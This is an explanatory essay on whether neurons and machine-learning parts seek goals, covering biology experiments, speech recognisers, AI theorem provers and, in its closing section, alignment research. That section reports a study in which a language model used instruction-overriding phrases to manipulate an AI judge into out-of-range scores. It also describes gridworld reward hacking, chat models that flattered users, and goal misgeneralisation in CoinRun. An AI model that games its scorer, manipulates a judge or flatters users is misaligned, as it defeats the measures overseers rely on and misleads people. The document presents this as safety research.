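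These findings show that a period of abnormal input can change neurons for a long time. They don't show that neurons learn from the results of their own firing, because the current flowed whether a neuron fired or not. Hebb's rule explains much of this evidence without reward, since an exciting current makes neurons fire more readily while their inputs are active, which strengthens the connections. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to compare how a neuron changes when a signal arrives only after it fires with how it changes when the same signal arrives regardless of whether it fires.

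### Rewarding one neuron

Researchers have often rewarded an animal for the activity of one of its neurons. In experiments described in *A Learning Theory for Reward-Modulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity with Application to Biofeedback*, monkeys watched a lit pointer that showed how fast one neuron was firing, and received food for raising or lowering the rate. They learned this within minutes. Some could change the rates of two neurons independently when the cells were only a few tenths of a millimetre apart. *Operant conditioning of motor cortex neurons reveals neuron-subtype-specific responses* reports similar learning with 57 neurons in nine rats.

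But the food goes to the animal, not the neuron, so a monkey may have learned a slight movement or a way of paying attention that happens to involve the neuron. In a similar experiment with rats in 1965, James Olds withheld rewards when his equipment detected movement, but he couldn't rule out movements too small to detect.

In *Neuronal Mechanisms of Intelligence*, Stein and Belluzzi (1984) tested single cells in thin slices of rat hippocampus kept alive in a dish. They placed a fine glass tube next to each cell and defined a burst as a number of pulses that the cell reached in only 2 percent of half-second samples. Whenever the cell produced a burst, a computer released a droplet of dopamine onto it. In another phase, the cell received a matching series of droplets at regular intervals, with a delay if it had just produced a burst. The Air Force paid for the research, and Stein and Belluzzi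 credited Klopf's theory as its basis.

| Treatment | Experiments | More bursts, with the control phase | More bursts, no control phase | No clear increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine after bursts | 17 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Dopamine regardless of bursts | 12 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Cocaine after bursts | 48 | 11 | 12 | 25 |
| Cocaine regardless of bursts | 13 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Salt water | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

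Dopamine increased bursting when it followed bursts, but the same droplets given independently of bursts tended to reduce firing. A drug that simply stimulated the cell would not do this. The cells did not learn when only every second burst earned a droplet, and they did not relearn faster after a break, as animals usually do. Stein and Belluzzi suggested that those abilities might belong to networks of neurons.

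The experiments have weaknesses. When a cell failed to respond within five minutes, the researchers increased the dose, which gave the cell several chances to respond. They also left out experiments in which equipment problems or overdoses had interfered. They tested other chemicals in only a few trials each, so the evidence that dopamine is special is weak.

Even so, this is the best direct evidence here that a neuron can learn from what follows its own activity. It also counts against Klopf's view that neurons seek excitation. Dopamine usually inhibits these cells immediately, so they were repeating behaviour that brought them less excitation in the short term. Stein and Belluzzi therefore proposed a unit that responds to particular chemicals, whether they excite or inhibit it. In their proposal, reward changes the cell's internal tendency to fire instead of the strength of a synapse.

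Research on the sea slug *Aplysia* supports the same conclusion. In *Operant Reward Learning in Aplysia*, Brembs, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2002) trained the animals with rewards and found changes in B51, a neuron important for the rewarded behaviour. They produced similar changes in the single cell by giving it dopamine that depended on its own activity. According to *Cellular mechanisms of operant and classical conditioning*, reward training made B51 easier to excite, while training with paired stimuli made it harder to excite. The direction of the change thus depended on what the animal was learning, which would be odd if B51 were always trying to increase its own excitation.

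### Klopf's revised neuron

Klopf changed his own theory in 1988, in *A Neuronal Model of Classical Conditioning*. The new version, which he called the drive-reinforcement model, was designed to fit experiments like Pavlov's, where an animal learns that one event comes before another. In the 1972 model, a high level of excitation acted as a reward. In the revised model, a *change* in the neuron's activity drives learning:

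Δ*w* = Δ*y* × (*c*₁|*w*₁|Δ*x*₁ + *c*₂|*w*₂|Δ*x*₂ + …)

Here Δ*y* is the latest change in the neuron's output, Δ*x*₁ is the rise in an input one time step earlier, Δ*x*₂ is the rise two steps earlier, and so on for a few steps. A fall in the input counts as zero. The *w*s in the brackets are the synapse's strength at those earlier times, and the *c*s set how much each delay matters.

An effect called blocking shows why the change is useful. If an animal has learned that a bell comes before food, and a light then appears together with the bell, the animal learns little about the light. The 1972 rule would strengthen the light's synapses anyway, because food still brings excitation after the neuron fires. Suppose that the bell ends just as the food arrives, and food raises the neuron's output to 1. Before training, the output rises from 0 to 1 when food arrives, so Δ*y* is 1. Once the bell alone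 raises the output to 0.8, food adds only 0.2, so if a light is introduced at that point, its synapses gain little strength.

The revised rule also explains why animals often learn slowly at first and then faster. Each change is proportional to the synapse's current strength, so a weak synapse grows slowly and speeds up as it strengthens.

A neuron following the new rule can learn to anticipate food that arrives whatever the neuron does, so it doesn't need to learn which of its actions bring food. Klopf concluded that learning without evaluative feedback from the environment is fundamental to natural intelligence. This was a large concession, because his earlier theory had centred on each neuron's response to such feedback.

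### Learning from a broadcast signal

Other researchers kept the idea of learning from reward but replaced private excitation with a signal that reaches many neurons. In a common version, each synapse keeps a temporary record, *e*, of recent activity on both sides. The record rises if an incoming pulse came just before the neuron fired, and falls if it came just after. A broadcast signal *D*, which may represent dopamine, then turns the record into a lasting change:

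Δ*w* = *α* × *D* × *e*

This can explain how a monkey learns to control one neuron but not its neighbour. Both neurons receive the same signal, but only the controlled neuron's activity reliably comes before it.

The rule doesn't always increase reward, however. Leaving out *α*, the average change is

(average *D*) × (average *e*) + covariance of *D* and *e*

The covariance measures whether *D* tends to be high when *e* is high, so this part reflects reward. The other part is present even if the neuron has no effect on reward. If *D* averages 0.2, *e* averages 0.5 and the covariance is 0.05, the average change is 0.15, and two-thirds of it is unrelated to the neuron's effect on reward. The unwanted part disappears if *D* averages zero. A prediction error averages close to zero once the predictions are good. Recordings from monkeys since the 1990s have shown that many dopamine neurons signal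 something like a prediction error. They fire more after an unexpected reward and less when an expected one does not arrive.

*Coexistence of Reward and Unsupervised Learning During the Operant Conditioning* applies a rule of this kind to the monkey experiments, including one in which the animals learned to keep a neuron's firing rate low. Such models show that a broadcast signal could produce the learning. They assume dopamine delivers the signal, so they can't confirm that it does.

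Sebastian Seung gave the goal of seeking reward to a part smaller than the neuron, the synapse. A pulse that reaches a synapse often fails to release any chemical. In a 2003 paper, Seung proposed that this randomness lets synapses learn by trial and error. Reward after a release makes the synapse more likely to release next time, and reward after a failure makes it more likely to fail. Seung called such synapses "hedonistic" and proved that they follow the gradient of average reward, as Williams's randomly firing units do. In simulations, networks of these synapses learned to perform simple computations.

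Noise is a bigger problem for synapses than for neurons because there are far more synapses. Klopf cites an estimate that one large cell in the cerebellum receives about 100,000 excitatory inputs. If 100,000 synapses contributed equally to a shared reward, like the units in the earlier example of a large team, the useful signal for each would be about one three-hundredth of the noise.

In both accounts, the part is a member of a team and has no private interest like that of Klopf's original neuron.

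### Neurons that prefer a predictable world

According to some theories, neurons have a goal that involves no reward. One such theory is the free energy principle, which holds that a living system acts to reduce the surprise in what it senses. If this applies to neurons, researchers should be able to train them by making the results of bad actions unpredictable.

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, tried this with neurons from mouse embryos or human stem cells, grown on a grid of electrodes. The neurons played a version of the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position, and activity in two other regions moved the paddle up or down. After a hit, every electrode delivered the same pulses for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the neurons received four seconds of unpredictable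 stimulation, and the ball restarted in a random direction.

Both kinds of culture hit the ball more times in a row during minutes 6 to 20 than in the first five minutes. Electrodes without cells, cultures that received no information about the ball and a simulated player that moved at random did not improve. The human cultures did worse than some of these controls at first but better than all of them later. The 239 sessions of active play were not independent tests, because they came from only 20 cultures.

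A second experiment varied the feedback over 486 sessions. Cultures improved over time only with the full feedback. When silence replaced the feedback, they did not improve significantly, though later in a session they still did better than cultures whose ball bounced back after a miss.

Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues were among 30 scientists who challenged how Kagan and colleagues had presented their results, in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (2023). Kagan's team had used "sentience" to mean responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, a much weaker meaning than the usual one of having feelings. Kagan told *Scientific American* that the cultures show no signs of consciousness.

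The evidence that the cultures changed how they played doesn't depend on the choice of words, but it doesn't show what individual neurons were seeking. A hit brought predictable stimulation, but it also brought a rapid burst of pulses to every electrode, which Klopf could have called a reward. Separating these explanations would require comparing predictable and unpredictable feedback with the same amount and timing of stimulation. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, a later study of the same system, compares the cultures with deep reinforcement learning programs. This kind of comparison can show how quickly the cultures learn, but it doesn't settle the question about their goals.

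### Neurons as controllers

In *The Neuron as a Direct Data-Driven Controller* (2024), Jason Moore, Dmitri Chklovskii and colleagues proposed another goal for a neuron, which is to steer its surroundings towards a desired state. A neuron's output affects other neurons, and often the animal's body and environment, and some of these effects return to the neuron as input. In their theory, the neuron uses this loop to control its surroundings. It learns which outputs work by using past inputs and outputs directly, without first building a separate model of everything between its output and its input.

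The theory accounts for several facts about neurons. For example, synapses often strengthen when an input comes just before the neuron fires and weaken when it comes just after. A controller needs to treat these cases differently, because an earlier input may be a reason to act, while a later one may be a result of acting. Under the theory, variability in neurons is also useful, because a controller that always responds in the same way learns little about what its actions do. These facts were already known, though, and other theories explain some of them too. The theory also does not specify which state a particular neuron prefers.

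A controller of this kind is more like a thermostat than a heterostat, and there is good evidence that neurons regulate their own activity. In 1998 Gina Turrigiano and colleagues blocked inhibition in cultures of rat cortex, which made the neurons fire much more. Over the next two days, the excitatory synapses weakened and the neurons returned to near their earlier firing rate. When the researchers silenced the cultures instead, the synapses grew stronger. A neuron that acted to maximize its excitation would have kept its synapses strong when inhibition was blocked.

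If neurons strengthen synapses after some kinds of excitation, weaken them after others and learn from a chemical that inhibits them, "seeking excitation" is not a good description of what they do. Klopf's defenders could answer that he had allowed for limits on excitation and that neurons might still seek it within those limits, but that version of his claim predicts less and is harder to refute.

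The broader claim that a neuron's learning can be described as maximising something is much easier to defend. Researchers have proposed reward, predictability and closeness to a desired state as the quantity maximised, and with so many options, some description will probably fit. The claim becomes informative only when researchers specify the quantity before the experiment. Stein and Belluzzi came closest to this by naming dopamine in advance and testing whether its timing mattered.

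None of these experiments tests whether engineers should copy neurons. If neurons do learn from a broadcast signal, that would be a reason to use a shared reward where backpropagation is impractical, but it would not support Klopf's proposal that each part should seek its own excitation.

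## What has achieved speech recognition and theorem proving

Engineers have built machines that recognise speech and prove theorems without first settling how neurons learn. We can test a 1980 forecast against these machines. In the foreword to Barto and Sutton's report, Nico Spinelli, one of the project's leaders, predicted that only goal-seeking components would let researchers understand abilities such as image understanding. At the time, the project had shown only that small networks of such components could adapt.

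To "understand" these abilities could mean explaining how brains produce them, which is still an open problem, or building machines that have them. The second meaning fits the contract, which was about components for machines, and it can be checked. For image understanding, the turning point came in 2012, when a network trained by backpropagation won the ImageNet competition for recognising objects in photographs. No part of the network had its own goal. Its five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3 percent of the images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

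### Speech recognition

By 1980 researchers at Carnegie-Mellon and IBM were already treating speech recognition as a problem in statistics. Given a recording *X*, their systems looked for the words *W* that maximise

*P*(*X* | *W*) × *P*(*W*)

The first factor is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound, and the second is the probability of the words themselves. Suppose the sound fits "I'd like too" slightly better than "I'd like two", with probabilities of 0.003 and 0.002. If the probability of the words is 0.0001 for "I'd like too" and 0.0004 for "I'd like two", the products are 0.0000003 and 0.0000008, so the system correctly chooses "two".

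The first factor usually came from a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of states. Each state stands for a fragment of a sound and has probabilities for which state comes next and which sounds it produces. Training adjusted these probabilities to make the recorded speech likely given its transcript, and later versions of training also made wrong transcripts less likely. The system's goal was to find the most probable words, but the states were entries in a table of probabilities and had no goals.

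Models of this kind led the field for about three decades. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu at Microsoft kept the chain of states but used a neural network to identify which state each slice of sound belonged to. This cut errors on telephone conversations by about a third. In 2015 the Chinese company Baidu introduced Deep Speech 2, which had no hand-designed states. It learned to turn sound directly into letters by training on about 12,000 hours of transcribed English recordings.

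Facebook's wav2vec 2.0 (2020) then removed most of the need for transcripts. It hides stretches of a recording from the network, which must pick out the hidden sound from among 100 wrong candidates taken from the same recording. If the network gives the right candidate a probability *p*, its error is −log *p*, which falls from 0.69 to 0.11 as *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.9. This task can be scored without knowing the words, so the network could train on 53,000 hours of untranscribed speech. It then needed very few transcripts to learn to recognise speech well.

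The table gives word error rates. A word error rate is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The telephone and audiobook figures aren't comparable, because people reading aloud speak much more clearly than people chatting.

| System | What it learned to do | Test | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model, 2011 | Prefer correct transcripts to wrong ones | Telephone conversations | 27.4% |
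| Statistical model with a neural network, 2011 | Identify the state behind each slice of sound | Telephone conversations | 18.5% |
| Deep Speech 2, 2015 | Write the transcript letter by letter | Audiobooks | 5.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0, 2020, with 10 minutes of transcribed speech | Identify hidden sounds, then transcribe | Audiobooks | 4.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0, 2020, with 960 hours of transcribed speech | The same | Audiobooks | 1.8% |
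| NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen, 2025 | Transcribe, using a language model already trained on text | Audiobooks | 1.6% |

The 4.8 percent error rate is the most significant result because wav2vec 2.0 reached it with ten minutes of transcribed speech, which eases the dilemma of learning with a teacher. However, wav2vec 2.0 also used a language model trained on ordinary text.

Speech recognition is now close to solved for clear speech, but not for harder recordings. Canary-Qwen, which led a public ranking of speech recognisers in July 2025 with an average error rate of 5.6 percent over eight tests, still got about one word in ten wrong in recordings of meetings.

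Backpropagation trained all four of the neural systems in the table, so their units had no goals either.

### A prover with an exact critic

Reward played a much larger part in theorem proving. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system modelled on AlphaZero. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A Lean user builds a proof by applying small programs called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved, and a core program called the kernel verifies the finished proof.

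Lean is an unusually good critic, in Barto and Sutton's sense, because it never gives credit for an argument that merely looks convincing. AlphaProof's training made use of this only in the last of four steps:

1. A network with 3 billion adjustable numbers learned to predict the next word or symbol in a large body of code and mathematical writing.
2. It learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean.
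3. A separate language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements.
4. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, and learned from the attempts that Lean accepted.

Translation errors in the third step did little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that the system can practice proving or disproving.

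The reward was −1 for every tactic, which favours short proofs. When a proof splits into parts that must all be completed, the system counts only the longest part. If one part takes three tactics and another takes five, the total is −5 rather than −8. The network also learned to estimate this total from any point in a proof, and a search program used its estimates to decide which approaches to pursue.

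The reinforcement stage took about 80,000 chip-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's processors running for 20 days. Throughout this stage, AlphaProof's success rate on test problems it had not seen in training kept rising from the level it had reached by imitation. For especially hard problems, it generated many variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on those before returning to the original. On sets of olympiad and university competition problems, this raised the share solved by about 15 percentage points over 12 chip-hours of searching.

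At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. Together with a geometry program, it scored as well as a silver medallist, though it needed days of computing while the contestants had hours.

AlphaProof had a specialised goal, since it was rewarded only for finding proofs. It achieved this goal after first learning to predict text, which gave it a broad starting point. The reward guided the whole system, while gradients adjusted its units.

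### General-purpose models and the results of 2026

General-purpose models soon became strong competitors to specialised provers. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, writing their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit.

In May 2026 a model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI described it as a general-purpose reasoning model, without special training for mathematics or a purpose-built search through proof strategies. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and a Lean version followed. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the original proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version 1.2 million lines, mostly because the argument relied on a deep earlier result.

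Many more results followed, and computers have checked some much more thoroughly than others. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the largest batch, 722 manuscripts, on 6 October 2026, with Lean versions of "many of the proofs". About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The model had also failed on thousands of other problems, which OpenAI did not publish. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

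Several of the most famous claims stand on different footings:

- **The Navier–Stokes problem.** In September OpenAI announced a proof, with a Lean version, that the flow of an initially smooth fluid can break down in a finite time.
- **The Exponential Time Hypothesis.** Computer scientists had widely assumed that a standard problem in logic always takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case. OpenAI announced a disproof in October. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that the Lean version establishes a slightly weaker bound than the paper, though still enough to refute the hypothesis.
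- **Yang–Mills theory.** OpenAI also said in October that its model had proved that this theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of physicists examined it, so outsiders couldn't check it.
- **Matrix multiplication.** A paper of 24 November claims to settle how fast computers can multiply large tables of numbers. Lean has checked part of it, as Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports. Two researchers then noticed another potentially important theorem among the intermediate steps, which nobody had fully checked.
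- **The Riemann hypothesis.** The blogger thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the Lean community has verified a proof that Alpöge, a mathematician, found with Anthropic's model Claude. This is a second-hand report of a very large claim. By Alpöge's own account, he led the way to the right setting and Claude did the most striking work after that.

A Lean check shows that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what the accompanying paper says. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean code in the Navier–Stokes work doesn't correspond to the written proof. Hansen still thinks the code contains a genuine solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Even with the most exact checker available,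 people still have to confirm that the formal statement is the right one.

### Broad training and units without goals

One point in favour of generality is that the best speech recognisers and theorem provers got much of their skill from broad training, such as predicting hidden sounds or the next word of a text, before they learned a particular task. A general-purpose model later achieved results in mathematics that no specialised prover had.

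This generality has limits. Predicting text exercises many skills, but it is a single well-defined task, unlike obtaining as much reward as possible in an arbitrary environment. Successful systems have also followed broad training with a narrower goal. Most speech recognisers still finish their training with transcripts, and AlphaProof finished with rewards for proofs.

The evidence goes against the forecast about the parts. If OpenAI's unreleased model resembles its earlier reasoning models, it learned first to predict text and then from reward, and gradients adjusted its units in both stages. Gradients also adjusted the units in AlphaProof and the speech networks. Engineers have built systems with abilities well beyond what the Air Force asked for in 1977 without giving the parts their own goals.

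The units in these networks don't learn from the results of their own actions, so they aren't goal-seeking in the sense Barto and Sutton meant. One could still defend the forecast by describing every unit as seeking low error, but then any network trained by backpropagation would count as a network of goal-seeking components, and the forecast would rule out almost nothing.

A better defence is that the record reflects where people put their effort. Companies have spent enormous sums on backpropagation and on chips that run it well, and very little on networks of self-interested units. Success without such units shows that these tasks don't require them, but not that they would have failed with the same investment.

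Similar forecasts have continued. In 2020 Ott, whose reward-seeking units learned to balance a pole, wrote that deeper models, larger datasets and better-designed measures of error were probably not the way to human-level intelligence, because intelligence comes from units that follow local rules and seek their own reward. Ott could still be right in the long term, but deeper models and larger datasets have produced nearly all the progress since then.

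### Networks whose parts have local goals

Research on local goals has continued on a small scale. Much of it aims to replace backpropagation's backward pass with rules that let each part of a network improve on its own measure.

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to popularise backpropagation in the 1980s, proposed one such method in 2022. His forward-forward algorithm gives a goal to each *layer* of units. The layer should be very active when the network receives real data and much less active when it receives false data, such as a picture of a 7 with the label 3. Hinton measured activity by adding up the squares of the units' outputs. The layer's estimate that the data are real is

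*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*g* − *θ*))

where *g* is this sum and *θ* is a threshold. If two units have outputs of 1 and 2, *g* is 5, and with a threshold of 2 the estimate is about 0.95. The layer adjusts its weights to raise *p* for real data and lower it for false data. Before passing its outputs on, it scales them to a fixed overall size. Otherwise the next layer could copy the answer from the total activity without learning anything new.

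On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Hinton's networks misread about 1.4 percent of the test images, roughly the same as similar networks trained with backpropagation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the best of his networks got about 41 percent wrong, compared with 37 to 39 percent for networks of the same design trained with backpropagation. Both methods scored poorly on CIFAR-10 because the networks were simple.

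In work published in 2025, Abdullah Makkeh and colleagues gave goals to individual units. Each unit receives data and context, such as the correct label during training. Their theory divides the information in the unit's output into four parts: what only the data supply, what only the context supplies, what both supply separately, and what they supply only in combination. If data and context are always identical and the unit copies them, both separately supply all of its one bit of information. If they vary independently and the unit fires when exactly one of them is on, neither alone reveals anything about the output, so they supply the whole bit only in combination.

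A unit's goal is a weighted sum of these quantities, and the designer chooses the weights. To learn classification, a unit can maximise the information that the data and the label both supply, so that its output represents the image features that indicate the label. With other weights, similar units learned to compress data or to store memories. A related design, also from 2025, adds signals from neighbouring units and performed nearly as well as backpropagation on MNIST with a single hidden layer. This approach is attractive because people can see each unit's goal directly, which is difficult in a network trained by backpropagation.

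Predictive coding has had the most success on harder images. Each unit holds a value and receives a prediction of that value from the layer before. The network first adjusts the values to make the prediction errors small, then adjusts each weight using only the error and activity of the two units it connects.

The small network used earlier to explain backpropagation shows how this works. An input of 1 passes through weights of 2 and 3 to give an output of 6, when the correct output is 5. The network holds the output at 5 and looks for the hidden value *x* that minimises

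½(*x* − 2)² + ½(5 − 3*x*)²

The answer is 1.7, which puts the hidden unit 0.3 below its predicted value of 2 and the output 0.1 below its predicted value of 5.1. The first weight falls in proportion to 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, and the second in proportion to 0.1 × 1.7 = 0.17. Backpropagation also lowers both weights, but in the ratio 3 to 2.

In 2025 Luca Pinchetti and colleagues carefully compared predictive coding with backpropagation. In a fairly shallow image network, the best versions of predictive coding matched backpropagation on CIFAR-10, classifying close to 90 percent of images correctly. Adding layers usually improves networks trained with backpropagation, but it made those trained with predictive coding worse. The same year, Francesco Innocenti and colleagues showed that better scaling of the signals lets predictive coding train networks of more than 100 layers, though only on simple tasks.

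None of these parts is quite what Klopf had in mind. A forward-forward layer computes a score from its own activity and doesn't act on its surroundings to see what happens. Unlike a reward-seeking unit, it would carry on as before if someone reversed its output before the next layer received it. The task also comes from outside these networks, as labels or as false data that the designer prepares. These networks are evidence that parts with local goals can learn useful things, though at a scale far below that of AlphaProof or a modern speech recogniser.

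### The argument from low-power hardware

The practical benefit of local learning depends on the hardware. Backpropagation has to keep every layer's activity in memory until the corrections come back, while a forward-forward layer can adjust itself immediately. Hinton was particularly interested in analogue chips, where a voltage represents a unit's activity and how easily current flows through a component represents a weight. The resulting current is the product of the two, so the chip multiplies them using very little energy.

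No two analogue chips are exactly alike. Backpropagation needs an accurate description of each chip to compute the right corrections, but a forward-forward layer only has to measure its own activity, even if earlier layers are flawed. Units that learn from a broadcast reward would also learn despite such flaws, but their learning would be very noisy. Hinton presented the forward-forward method partly as a way to use low-power hardware without resorting to reinforcement learning.

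Weights learned on one analogue chip may not work on another, so the knowledge is lost if the chip fails, unless a replacement has already been trained to imitate it. Digital systems avoid this problem, and thousands of identical copies can learn from different data and share the results. Predictive coding can also require extra computation on ordinary computers, because the values may need many rounds of adjustment before each change to the weights. The energy savings are still mostly hypothetical and depend on chips that few people have.

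## Whether the system ends up with the goal its designers wanted

The methods described so far can make a system good at earning a score, but they don't determine what it will pursue in situations its designers didn't foresee. Designers can use a task, a reward or a goal for each part to build or train a system, and the resulting system may still pursue something else.

A system can fail to end up with the goal its designers wanted in two ways. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls these problems of outer and inner alignment. *Outer alignment* is the match between what the designer wants and the measure that guides training. If a cleaning robot earns reward for each gram of dust it picks up, it can earn more by tipping the dust out and picking it up again. *Inner alignment* is the match between the measure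 and the goal that the trained system pursues. A robot with a perfect reward for clean floors could still learn to seek the smell of polish if every clean floor in its training smelled of polish. Hubinger and colleagues use "inner alignment" only for systems that search among options by some internal standard, but other writers use it more loosely.

### A high score without the task

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe a language model that cheated when another model judged its work. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta, on 120 invented documents, including newspaper excerpts and scientific papers, which mentioned phrases that can make a language model ignore its instructions. Then they asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. When they told it that another language model would do the scoring,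 it tried to manipulate the judge in 4 percent of cases. This could make the judge return a score of 1,000, although its instructions limited scores to between 0 and 10.

When the task was to get the lowest score, the model adapted the trick to get −1,000, although none of the documents showed how to do this. It never tried anything similar when told that people would do the scoring.

The documents practically spelled out the trick, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would discover it unaided. Both models are also weak by current standards. But such cheating could grow if the score were also used for training. If an honest review scores 8, one successful trick scores as much as 125 honest reviews, and a rule like REINFORCE, which changes a network in proportion to the reward, would greatly strengthen the trick.

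Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system raises its reward in a way the designer didn't intend. The AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles that DeepMind researchers published in 2017, makes this easy to study. In one puzzle, a robot earns reward for tomatoes that look watered. It can stand on a square that makes every tomato look watered, and so earn a high reward without watering any.

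*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests language model agents in these gridworlds and finds that reinforcement learning does not correct their failures. This makes sense because the agents are trained on the same visible reward, which does not penalise the robot for neglecting the tomatoes. The paper also warns that better exploration and credit assignment may not be enough. Most methods for training many parts aim to correct each part more exactly, but if the reward measures the wrong thing, more exact corrections only produce the wrong behaviour faster.

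The same paper calls reward hacking a structural consequence of training capable models on a proxy, a measure that stands in for what the designer wants. Small puzzles can't establish a claim that broad, but there are signs of the problem in commercial systems too. The paper cites OpenAI chat models that flattered their users.

A model that learns to exploit one measure may also misbehave elsewhere. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that recent evidence suggests reward hacking generalises widely. Safety training doesn't reliably prevent wider harm. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that it can increase or reduce harmful behaviour during reinforcement learning, depending on the design of the training environment.

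One partial remedy limits how training can change the network. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that the main direction of change in the weights shifted much more in training runs that led to hacking than in clean runs. Their method keeps only the part of each update that lies along directions found in a clean reference. In a network with two weights, where clean training changes only the first, an update of (3, 4) would become (3, 0). On mathematical problems, this delayed the use of shortcuts and better preserved the model's performance. The delay is useful but doesn't fully solve the problem, and the method requires a clean reference.

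### A correct reward and a different goal

Even a reward that correctly describes the task can produce a system with a different goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin.

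Researchers trained an agent on 100,000 different levels of a game, all with the coin at the far right, and it became good at the game. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles. In training, "go to the coin" and "go to the right" had earned exactly the same reward, and the agent apparently learned the one that was easier to learn.

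The agent missed the coin somewhat less often than one that couldn't see coins would have, so it didn't ignore the coin completely.

Two other games show that the substitute goal can take different forms:

- In a maze, the agent learned to go to a yellow line. When Langosco and colleagues offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89 percent of the time, so it had mostly learned the colour and not the shape.
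- In a game with keys and chests, opening a chest earned reward and used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In new levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use.

Langosco and colleagues call these failures *goal misgeneralisation* and distinguish them from incompetence. They compare two explanations of a system's behaviour, either that it was acting to reach some goal or that it was following fixed reactions to what was in front of it. If the behaviour is more probable under the first explanation and the reward is still low, the system has misgeneralised its goal. In a test on simulated paths across a small grid, a path to the goal's old position had a probability above 0.999 of being goal-directed, while one based on a memorised route that no longer worked had a probability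 of about 0.07. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, so for the video games they had to infer the goal from the agent's behaviour.

The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward in the same way as the critic in Thomas's networks. The critic gave high values to images from the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the wall at the end. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor that followed the critic would have stopped there. But the agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

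The critic and the actor were trained with the same reward but learned different substitutes for it. The critic assigned high value to the wall, while the actor learned to go right. The problem can arise without goal-seeking units, since gradients trained the whole network.

More varied training helps. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, because in those levels only one of the two goals reliably earned the reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in it.

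*CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports a method that works after the original training. The agent had earned reward only for coins at the right-hand end of a level. It then kept learning in levels with the coin elsewhere, without any information about reward, and came to pursue the coin. This is encouraging, but the agent had access to the new levels, and a designer often won't know which new situations to provide.

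### What a reward does to a learner

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that a reward changes a learner without necessarily becoming its goal, and that the word "reward" is therefore misleading because it suggests something the learner wants.

Under the REINFORCE rule, for example, the reward affects how much a weight changes after the unit has acted. The reward isn't one of the unit's inputs, so the unit doesn't use it to choose an action. Once training stops, the reward is no longer used, and the system keeps the weights that led to it during training.

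Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button when it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led up to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later discovers that the button causes these changes, it could press the button itself, but Turner sees no reason why it would. Its training has strengthened the habit of putting rubbish away, and pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves rubbish on the floor.

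Turner argues that selecting systems for getting a lot of reward needn't produce systems that want reward, because training selects equally strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If the robot earns reward only by reaching a red door, training favours robots that seek red things just as much as robots that seek reward. Much as Klopf had, Turner also gives the example of evolution, where animals selected for reproducing needn't aim at it.

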